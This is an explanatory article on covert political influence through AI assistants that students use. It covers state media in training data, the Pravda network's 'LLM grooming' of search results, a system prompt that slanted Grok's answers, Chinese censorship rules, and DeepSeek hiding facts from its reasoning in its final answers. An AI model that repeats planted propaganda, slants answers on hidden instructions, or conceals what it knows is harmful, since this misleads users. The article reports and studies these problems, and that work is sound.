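# Covert Political Influence Through AI Assistants Used for Homework and Research

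## How AI assistants produce answers, and what counts as covert influence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek are chatbots that people use to look things up, summarize long texts and draft essays. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text until it can continue almost any text plausibly. Covert political influence is a shift in users' political views that an assistant causes when nobody has told those users which way it leans or what its operator wants. Governments, owners and outside groups all have ways to cause such a shift, and it can also happen unintentionally. The size of the danger is unsettled. In experiments, chatbots instructed to argue openly for a position are very persuasive, but the one long test of hidden persuasion in everyday use found a very small effect.

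A sixteen-year-old writing an essay about a rail strike might ask an assistant to summarise what caused the strike and who was to blame. A few seconds later she has four paragraphs. Many people with different jobs and interests influenced those paragraphs, and she can see very little of what they did.

### From training text to finished answer

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer collects text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. If most articles on rail strikes in the collection open with stranded passengers and reach the pay dispute near the end, the model's most likely account of a strike will tend to follow the same order, even though nobody entered an opinion about strikes. The developer can change this by choosing and weighting sources. Anyone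 who publishes enough text where the developer's software will gather it can also change it, though less directly. The student can't see the collection, and even a complete list of its contents would not let her trace a given sentence in an answer back to its origin.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is poor at answering questions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on sample conversations and on comparisons, in which human raters or another model pick the better of two replies and training makes similar replies more likely. The raters' guidelines involve political choices, such as whether a question about blame should get a verdict or an account of what each side says, and which subjects the model should refuse to discuss. The developer makes these choices, but its owner or government can put pressure on it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone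 can download and modify its parameters, a third party can redo post-training to suit its own preferences and offer the result under a new name. Students can observe only the model's behaviour, such as a refusal or a careful paragraph on both sides. Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but these don't show how closely the models match them.

The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator's software places before every conversation. The operator may be the developer or another business, such as a school software company that rents the model. One added sentence telling the model to stress the harm strikes do to the public could slant every later summary of a strike, and the operator could delete it the next day. In May 2025, a changed system prompt led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to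 bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed because the result was so clumsy. They usually cannot see the prompt, and when a company publishes one, they have to trust that it is the version in use.

Retrieval matters most for recent events, which the pretraining text may not cover. The assistant searches the web and copies passages from a handful of pages into the model's input, and the model bases its summary largely on those passages. Whoever runs the search decides how to rank pages, and publishers can write pages that rank well. If a newspaper blocks AI companies' software, the assistant has to rely on outlets that don't. Students can inspect this part of the process more easily than any other, because assistants commonly link to the pages they used. But a student can't see which pages the search passed over, and has to read the originals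 to learn what the summary left out.

Her own wording also affects the answer, since asking the assistant to explain "who was to blame" encourages it to name a culprit. A paragraph that plays down the workers' case looks the same whether the slant came from the training text, the raters' guidelines, one line in the system prompt or the top search result. It is therefore much easier to show that an assistant is slanted than to show that somebody slanted it deliberately.

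### Slant, covert influence, persuasion and manipulation

Slant is a consistent tilt of answers toward one political side, whether or not anyone intended it. Establishing slant takes many answers, because one lopsided paragraph about one strike could be chance. A fair amount of slant is probably unintended and results from the mix of training text and the habits of raters.

An assistant covertly influences a user when it shifts her view and its slant or aim has not been disclosed to her. The influence need not be intentional, so an accidental slant that shifts users' views counts, while a secret instruction that shifts nobody's view is only an attempt. This definition is broader than the everyday sense of "covert", which suggests a plot, but it fits the user's position, which is the same whether or not the slant was intended. Intention still matters when deciding who is responsible and what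 would fix the problem.

In overt persuasion, the assistant openly argues for a position. If the student asks for the strongest case for the strikers and gets it, she knows she is reading one side's argument. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by its method. Persuasion offers people reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation skips that process by deceiving them. Many definitions of manipulation also include methods that bypass reasoning without false statements, such as playing on fear or wearing a person down by repetition. This broader definition suits chatbots better because a chatbot can keep up a conversation for as long as the user stays.

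Whether influence is open and whether it is manipulative are separate questions, which is why these terms get confused. A chatbot that announces it is campaigning for the rail company and then invents accident statistics is overt and manipulative. An assistant with an undisclosed slant that gives only true, checkable reasons is covert, but none of its individual statements manipulates anyone. Whether hiding the slant is itself deception may depend on what the operator knows. If the operator doesn't know about the slant, it is hard to say who is deceiving whom. If the operator knows and lets users believe the assistant is neutral, it seems fair to call this deception, because users have a false belief about their source even if everything they come to believe about the strike is true.

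Accurate summaries that leave things out are harder to classify. Suppose the student's summary correctly gives the date the strike began, the share of trains it stopped, the losses to local businesses and the final pay rise, but omits that the workers' pay had lagged behind prices for five years. A four-paragraph summary has to omit nearly everything, so this omission alone proves little. To test for slant, a researcher could make the same request about forty strikes and count how often the summaries omit the workers' grievance and how often they omit the employer's losses. If the grievance is missing from thirty summaries and the losses from five, that is strong evidence of slant, even if every sentence is accurate. The omission is also covert influence if it leaves the student thinking worse of the strikers than she would have if she had known the missing fact. It becomes manipulation when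 someone chose the omission to produce that belief. Ordinary fact-checking will miss all of this because it only catches false statements.

The other awkward case is a user who knows the owner's politics but not the instruction. Suppose a student knows that the assistant's owner campaigns publicly against trade unions, but not that the system prompt contains a line about strikes. Like the reader of a partisan newspaper, she has some warning and can discount what she reads, but she doesn't know by how much or on which subjects. An assistant can contradict its owner on many questions, so if she discounts every answer equally, she might distrust a sound one about tax and still trust the one about strikes too much. A newspaper's critics can also read the same page she does, whereas her summary may appear only on her screen. Knowing the owner's politics gives her grounds for suspicion, but the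 influence is still covert, though less so than for a user who knows nothing. It therefore makes sense to treat disclosure as a matter of degree.

### How many pupils and students use assistants

The student in the example is typical. In the United States, 70% of 13- to 17-year-olds use AI tools for schoolwork, according to *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers conducted in April and May 2026 for the non-profit Common Sense Media. Of those users, 68% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and a quarter say that they sometimes use an answer unchanged. Half a year earlier, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 57% to search for information, and about four in ten to summarise articles, books or videos. Pew asked about chatbots,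 while Common Sense Media asked about any AI tool, including writing aids like Grammarly, so the difference between 54% and 70% should not be read as growth.

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% of British undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work, 49% to summarise an article and 36% to search the internet. The survey polled 1,054 students in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Only 8% said they mostly use AI and rarely consult traditional sources, so most still have something to check an answer against. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% of American college students use AI in their coursework at least weekly, and 45% use it daily or weekly to do research for papers. Gallup drew its sample from an online panel that people join by choice,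 which may overrepresent heavier users of technology.

The widest international figure comes from PISA, the OECD's tests for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that, on average across its member countries, 14% of pupils never or almost never use chatbots for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire. About 46% use them for learning at least weekly, according to PISA data cited in EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026).

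Students sometimes use AI without choosing to consult an assistant. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that three quarters of American 9- to 17-year-olds have used or interacted with the AI summaries that search engines place among their results, and that only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Surveys differ on how many are taught to judge whether information from AI is trustworthy. In that survey, 51% had heard how to do this from their school or a teacher, but in the later survey on schoolwork, 26% of teenagers said a teacher had discussed it in class. University students are somewhat warier. Of the British undergraduates, 32% named biased results as a reason to use AI less, down from 37% a year before.

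None of these figures measure political use. The surveys count help with quadratic equations the same way as a summary of a strike, though only the summary involves politics. The closest measure is Pew's finding that about one teenager in five gets news from chatbots. Political questions make up a small part of everyday conversations with assistants, so the percentages above show how many people a slanted assistant could reach, but they are weak evidence of how often it would have a chance to slant a political answer.

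### How researchers measure a shift in opinion

Surveys of users cannot show that an assistant changed anyone's mind. People who already sympathise with strikers may pick different assistants or ask different questions, so their opinions would differ from other users' even if the assistants had no influence. Experiments address this by randomly assigning people either to read a slanted summary or to join a control group. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is the effect of the summary.

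Giving the control group a balanced summary of the strike isolates the effect of the slant. If the group reads about something unrelated instead, the measured effect also includes the effect of learning anything about the strike.

Suppose both groups rate how justified the strike was, before and after, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The slanted group's average rises from 50 to 54. If the control group's average stays at 50, the effect is four points. If the control group's average rises to 52, perhaps because of sympathetic news coverage that week, the effect is two points.

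A four-point difference in the average does not show that 4% of people changed sides. Three invented populations show why. In each, the control group's average is 50.

| Opinions before | What the summary does | Average | Share who cross 50 | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 20, half at 80 | Moves everyone up 4 points | 50 to 54 | None | 0.13 |
| Half at 20, half at 80 | Moves one person in ten from 20 to 60 and nobody else | 50 to 54 | 10% | 0.13 |
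| Half at 48, half at 52 | Moves everyone up 4 points | 50 to 54 | 50% | 2.0 |

The last column uses the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions are spread. If half the people are at 20 and half at 80, everyone is 30 points from the average, so the SD is 30 and a four-point effect is 4 ÷ 30, or about 0.13 SD. If opinions cluster at 48 and 52, the SD is 2 and the same four-point effect is 2 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. They can't work out from the result how many people switched, because the first two populations have the same effect in SD but quite different numbers of people who switched.

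A shift in opinion may not change a vote. Someone whose rating of a strike moves from 48 to 52 may still vote based on taxes or habit, or not vote at all. Simon compares an average shift of ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. To measure effects on votes, a study has to ask people how they intend to vote or, better, find out how they voted.

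How much we can trust a small difference depends on the sample size. With a standard deviation of 30 and 500 people in each group, the margin of error around the four-point difference is about 3.7 points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly eight points. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points.

Effects measured right after a single reading also don't reflect how rarely users may read such a text. Researchers who study everyday use often report the intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone they assigned to the slanted assistant, including people who never asked it anything political. If the summary moves its readers by four points and one user in ten ever requests one, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.4 points. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures the assistant's effect on its users as a whole.

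## How state media reaches models through training data and web search

A government that controls its country's newspapers also shapes the text that foreign developers collect for pretraining, whether or not it intends to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, May 2026) traces this route in six studies. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, so researchers can look for the same wording elsewhere. The sixth compares 37 other countries.

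The team used two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects. One held 530,694 newspaper articles traceable to government scripts, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

### Scripted news in the training text

The team compared these articles with the roughly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. Software scored each document from 0 to 1 by how much its five-word sequences overlapped with those in a state article, and counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. Human readers generally suspected copying at that level of overlap. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was roughly the same for documents about football or the weather, but it ranged from 3% to 24% for those that mention political leaders and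 institutions. A model trained on such text learns a fair amount about Chinese politics in the party's own wording.

When the team searched for state-coordinated media and Chinese Wikipedia text in the same way, using collections of similar size, the state media matched 12 times as many documents. This gap is large, and it is a fairer measure than comparing the 1.64% with the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's own domain. That comparison gives a ratio of about 41, which exaggerates the gap because it counts copies of state text on any website but leaves out copies of Wikipedia on other sites.

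Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, and the rest came from other sites that had picked up the wording. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* describes how the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary web text. A developer who blocked every official Chinese news site would therefore still collect most of this material.

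Researchers can inspect CulturaX, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the text they train on, so the team tested what the companies' models had memorised. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something very close to the rest. Depending on the model, it did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the general Chinese web. By the team's measure, the state phrases were less predictable than the common ones, so the result is not explained by their being easier to guess. The models were very likely trained on state-coordinated media, but the test cannot show that this changed any of their answers.

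### What extra training on scripted news does to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose training they could control and which had been trained on very little Chinese text. They gave copies of it extra pretraining on Chinese documents, then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the new answer or the original model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, the new answers would have been judged more favourable about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, they were judged more favourable almost 80% of the time. The comparisons did not measure how much more favourable the answers became.

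That result alone could not show that the scripts were responsible. Chinese writers may describe their country more warmly than English-language writers do, even without official direction, and news about a party congress tends to use the party's vocabulary, whoever writes it. The team therefore trained other copies of Llama 2 on two further sets of documents. One was general Chinese web text with state-coordinated media removed, to measure the effect of Chinese-language text in general. The other was state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, on the same topics and from the same years as the scripted articles, to account for subject matter and the general habits of Chinese newspapers. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect, so the scripts had an effect beyond these other influences.

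When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democracy that "fully reflects people's democracy".

The experiment probably overstates the effect on a commercial model. The scripted news came at the end of Llama 2's training, and models retain recent text better than earlier text. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are scattered among vastly more documents, and the developer then applies far more elaborate post-training. The team repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1, but they present the work as evidence of a plausible mechanism and do not claim to have reproduced any company's training process.

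### The same question in two languages

The extra training affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, more weakly, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and it had some effect in English. This suggested a test for models that outsiders cannot retrain. If state-coordinated media has influenced ChatGPT, its answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government when a user asks a question in Chinese than when the user asks the same question in English.

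The team put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated every answer into the other language so that the judges, nine research assistants, could not tell which prompt had produced it. Asked to pick the more favourable answer in each pair, the judges chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For control questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. This rules out the possibility that the model is simply more flattering about everything in Chinese.

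A larger audit that used a model as the judge found the same gap in four commercial models, and it was wider in the bigger ones. The Chinese answer won 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Greater capability may have made the problem worse if bigger models absorb more of their training text.

Because researchers' questions may differ from those of real users, the team also looked at WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Half of the Chinese-language political requests in their sample asked for text for school essays or work tasks related to Chinese politics. Another 30% asked for information or opinions, and 18% for help with proofreading, translation or summaries. The team then repeated the two-language audit with 822 WildChat prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party, along with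 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers in Chinese were again more favourable than those in English. A pupil who asks in Chinese for an essay on the party is therefore likely to receive a more favourable one than a pupil who asks in English.

### Thirty-seven countries

For the international comparison, the team chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Turkmenistan qualifies, so most text in Turkmen presumably comes from inside the country, under its government's control. Spanish would not work because text from Mexico, Spain and Argentina would be mixed together. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more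 the models' answers in the national language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were much the same, or slightly more critical in the national language.

This is only a correlation. Countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways that could affect a model. They may have less text online, models may handle their languages badly, and people who fear the police may write politely about the president even without the influence of state media. The team ruled out one other explanation by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear, so these languages do not make a model's answers more favorable to governments in general. Researchers cannot assign press freedom to countries at random, so the evidence of cause comes from the experiment with Llama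 2, which covers one country and a small model. The argument that state media has similar effects in dozens of countries depends on combining that experiment with the correlation.

The pattern also does not show that anyone planned it. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for general readers in Good Authority, reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but predicts that they will try in the future. China's scripts were meant for Chinese newspaper readers, and the slant they leave in foreign models may be a side effect.

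### The 2026 replication

The commercial models in these audits dated from 2023 and 2024, and their makers had largely retired them by the time the paper appeared, so the team reran the main audits on models from early 2026. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine of these, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The team used 828 questions and a panel of six models as judges. All nine models were still more favourable about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The international pattern also held. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse linear relationship.

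Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that is present in both, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Its Chinese answers won only 59% of the judgments in this test, where 50% would mean no gap, because its English answers are already strongly pro-China. In English it described the Chinese legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, explains that the team therefore also compared different models' answers in the same language. On that measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer. Training text may not be the main reason for its slant, because China's rules for AI services also bind its developer.

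Two changes in method limit what can be concluded from the replication. The team left out questions that a model refused to answer, which removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the scores cover only the questions each model answered. Messing also reports that newer models complete state phrases from memory far more often than the old ones did. Larger models do tend to memorise more, but some of the rise may come from a change in the prompt, because according to *Memorization Evidence* the team instructed only the newer models to continue the text without comment.

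### State media in web crawls and search results

A developer may train a model once and use it for months, whereas web search can bring an article into an answer on the day the article is published. Training data and search results come from much the same web, and state outlets have an advantage in both because they rarely charge readers or block AI companies' web crawlers.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measured part of that advantage. Its dataset, released in October 2026, contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, extracted from open web collections used for training. The paper counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, so it sorts outlets by whether a government controls the editors. The controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

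Most of the recent rise in controlled outlets' share of state media pages came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, the software that collects pages. The independent broadcasters' pages fell several-fold after mid-2024, while those of controlled outlets changed far less. State media as a whole also shrank, from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two shares gives an increase for controlled outlets from about 0.14% of English pages to about 0.18%. State media's share is much higher in languages with little text online, at 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. In Chinese it is only 0.2%, well below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in a different collection, probably because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites and missed copies elsewhere.

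The study then tested retrieval with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as which country Crimea belongs to, asked in Russian, Ukrainian and English. In one condition, the model could retrieve articles only from the state media of the country whose language the question used. Its answers shifted towards that country's claim, most strongly when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. When the model could retrieve from the state media of all the claimants, its answers differed less between languages but also agreed least with Wikipedia, which served as the answer key. Real assistants can search more than state media, so the experiment is a harsher test than ordinary use. It also used older models, GPT-4o and three smaller ones.

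*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found a similar dependence on language in assistants as people actually use them. The study, for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and the AI summaries in Google's results. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. During the Swedish election, the figure for Russian was 20.9%. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified state-owned sources as such.

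### The Pravda network: deliberate feeding or empty search results

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, may be an attempt to exploit this. It consists of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called the tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

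In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the network was "deliberately infiltrating" the material that chatbots retrieve.

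*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offered a less sinister explanation based on data voids, which are subjects on which a search turns up few reliable pages. If only Kremlin-linked sites mention an alleged event in a Ukrainian village, a chatbot that searches for it will find those sites, even if nobody designed them for chatbots. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. According to the University of Technology Sydney's account of the study (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers call their audit preliminary, and 13 prompts is a very small sample.

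*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a far larger audit, also found low rates. It put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from stories the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's version, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

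Researchers who look for the hardest cases get very different results. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), used only questions about data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude's presented it as true in 28% and Mistral's in 48%. One question asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Mistral said yes in one answer and said in another that it had found no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

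The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 31% used them without naming their source. A little over half refuted them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that almost a fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources, and that questions slanted in Russia's favour drew more of these citations.

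These figures differ mostly because they are based on different questions. GDI's 70% applies when a user asks about something that almost nobody but the Russian state has covered, while Greene and Shapiro's figures are much closer to what an ordinary user would see. Neither figure can be used to determine what the people behind the Pravda network want. They could be trying hard to feed chatbots and mostly failing, and if they are trying, data voids are where they would succeed. For this reason, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats both processes as real.

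The Latvian data fit neither account well. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the rest were to Russia's official media and institutions, operating under their own names. Those sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where a lack of other sources can't explain their presence. They also didn't become more frequent as the election approached, although a coordinated operation might have produced such an increase. In Russian-language searches, at least, the ordinary ranking of well-known state outlets seems to matter much more than the covert network.

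### Political campaigns

Election campaigns have begun to use what marketers call generative engine optimisation. They publish pages that answer likely questions directly, keep them open to crawlers and try to get other sites to repeat the wording, hoping that assistants will retrieve it. Detector Media's *LLM grooming* reports that government institutions, as well as disinformation networks, increasingly try to steer chatbots' answers. There is little public evidence on how well this works for candidates. It probably works best in small races, because the local press may have written almost nothing about a school board candidate, so the campaign's own site may be the fullest source an assistant can find.

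### Filtering the training text

Developers can remove state media from the training data before they train a model. Doing so early is better because, as Waight and colleagues note, the effect of particular training text is hard to undo later without damaging the model. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open-weight model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first used blacklists to remove websites linked to propaganda, many of which European authorities already ban. It still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so it used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they contained. It then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

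Blacklists are precise, but they miss copies on other sites, where most of the matched text in the Chinese data appeared. GDI found a similar limit with retrieval when it barred Claude from 191 listed sites. Those sites then appeared in the search results for one of 34 answers, down from 30, but about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before. However, 34 answers are too few to rule out a real difference.

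Deleting whole subjects catches the copies, but it also removes much that is not propaganda. Keyword filters cannot distinguish a Kremlin article about the war from an exiled Russian journalist's report on the same battle, or a state broadcaster's attack on gay people from a support group's advice to them. In languages with little online text, even a precise filter can remove a substantial share of what is available. Controlled outlets supply roughly a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the collection that Li and colleagues examined, so removing them would leave developers with even less Uyghur text.

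Someone also has to decide which outlets count as state-controlled. Li and colleagues relied on the State Media Monitor, a database whose researchers examine each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent body of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from the independent category to the controlled one. Compared with the previous year's labels, this raised the controlled share of English-language pages from American state media from zero to 58%, including articles published long before the change. A developer who used the 2025 labels to filter out controlled outlets would delete both Radio Free Asia's reports on the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the Chinese state's denials.

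## How the Chinese government shapes Chinese assistants

Chinese state media reaches foreign models mostly because there is so much of it on the open web. Chinese developers must also follow a law about what their assistants may write, and they must show the regulator that they comply before releasing an assistant to the public.

### From the 2023 rules to the release test

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues, which includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or divide the country, and content that harms the national image, which could include an accurate account of a massacre.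 The same article also bans pornography, violent content and ethnic hatred.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that offers a model only abroad is exempt. But the large Chinese developers also serve the home market, and probably see little reason to pay for a second, uncensored model.

Technical standards turn these broad values into a test with pass marks. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Bratislava think tank, describes what a provider must do to register a service. The provider submits 2,000 test questions covering political and other risks, and the model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It can refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.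 By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

The limit on wrongful refusals stops a developer from passing simply by blocking everything that sounds political. A developer can meet both requirements by training the model to answer in approved terms. The limit may be weak in practice, though, since CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the national standard by a Georgetown University research centre, also warns that competition among Chinese developers may make the standard's stricter parts hard to enforce.

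### How developers comply

Developers can begin with the training data. A committee under the internet regulator has released an approved collection of 50 billion tokens (fragments of words). The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* compares this with the roughly 410 billion tokens of filtered web text used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the approved collection is far too small to train a competitive model on its own. The existing censorship of the Chinese web probably has a larger effect. Developers who collect text from it will find few honest accounts of censored events, even if they don't try to exclude them.

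Post-training allows more precise control. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, developers tune their models to give answers in line with core socialist values. Some evidence suggests that this hides facts the model has already learned. CEIAS describes a 2025 paper in which Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning but were omitted or reworded in the answers, which means the model had learned them.

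The China Media Project, a research group, got Alibaba's Qwen3 to write out the rules it was following. For questions about China, the rules included "Keep the answer positive and constructive". For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the model wrote that it should be "neutral and objective". Qwen3 may have invented part of this account, but the difference between countries is hard to dismiss as invention.

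Filters on the hosted service are separate from the model. They can block a question before the model receives it, interfere with a web search, or remove an answer while the user is reading it. Censored Planet Lab, which studies internet censorship, collected the messages that users see when this happens. These range from a polite suggestion to talk about something else to a bare error code. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a case in which an answer was removed. In November 2026 the lab asked DeepSeek, in Spanish, whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. DeepSeek opened five web pages, including two reports about closed accounts, and began to summarise them, but the text then disappeared. A filter outside the model probably removed it, since the model had started to give a factual answer.

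### What remains after a download

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere avoids the developer's filters and system prompt. The effects of pretraining and post-training remain because they are in the parameters.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes tests on company reports in which Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the researchers used the official interface of its developer, Moonshot. Kimi answered all 20 when they sent the same questions through an intermediary. Depending on the route they use, researchers can therefore miss a filter or mistake its effects for the model's own behavior. Filters don't explain all censorship, however. CEIAS cites a study, R1dacted, which found that DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers when researchers ran it on their own machines.

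Retraining can remove much of the remaining censorship. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, covers two companies that released modified versions of Qwen models. Interpretic AI edited one model's parameters and reduced the number of censored answers from 98 to 4 on a set of 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Hirundo reduced the share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers from another Qwen model from 46.6% to 4.0% on its own set of 500 questions. Both companies were testing their own products, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November 2026. Interpretic also warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

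An outside tester reached a more cautious conclusion. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the model-testing company Vals AI, found that some retrained Qwen versions were less favourable to China but still sometimes showed the original slant. A student may not know that her homework app is built on Qwen, and how much slant she sees depends on whether the app's maker retrained the model and how well.

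Hosting a Chinese model in Europe does little by itself to prevent propaganda and refusals. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers from models offered by European companies to questions that are sensitive in China. For GLM, a Chinese model available from the French company Mistral, 64% of the answers in Chinese and 47% of those in English were propaganda or refusals.

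### Refusal, omission and official doctrine

Suppose a student asks how the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square ended. The Chinese army cleared the square and the streets around it on the night of 3–4 June, killing hundreds of people and possibly many more. The table gives three invented answers modeled on documented ones.

| Type of answer | What the assistant writes | What the student can notice |
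|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that. Let's talk about something else." | The subject is blocked |
| Omission | "Students gathered from April, calling for dialogue and action against corruption. The protests ended in early June, and economic reform picked up again a few years later." | Nothing, unless she already knows about the killings |
| Official doctrine | "The government took firm measures against political turmoil, which protected stability and made China's later prosperity possible." | Perhaps a one-sided tone |

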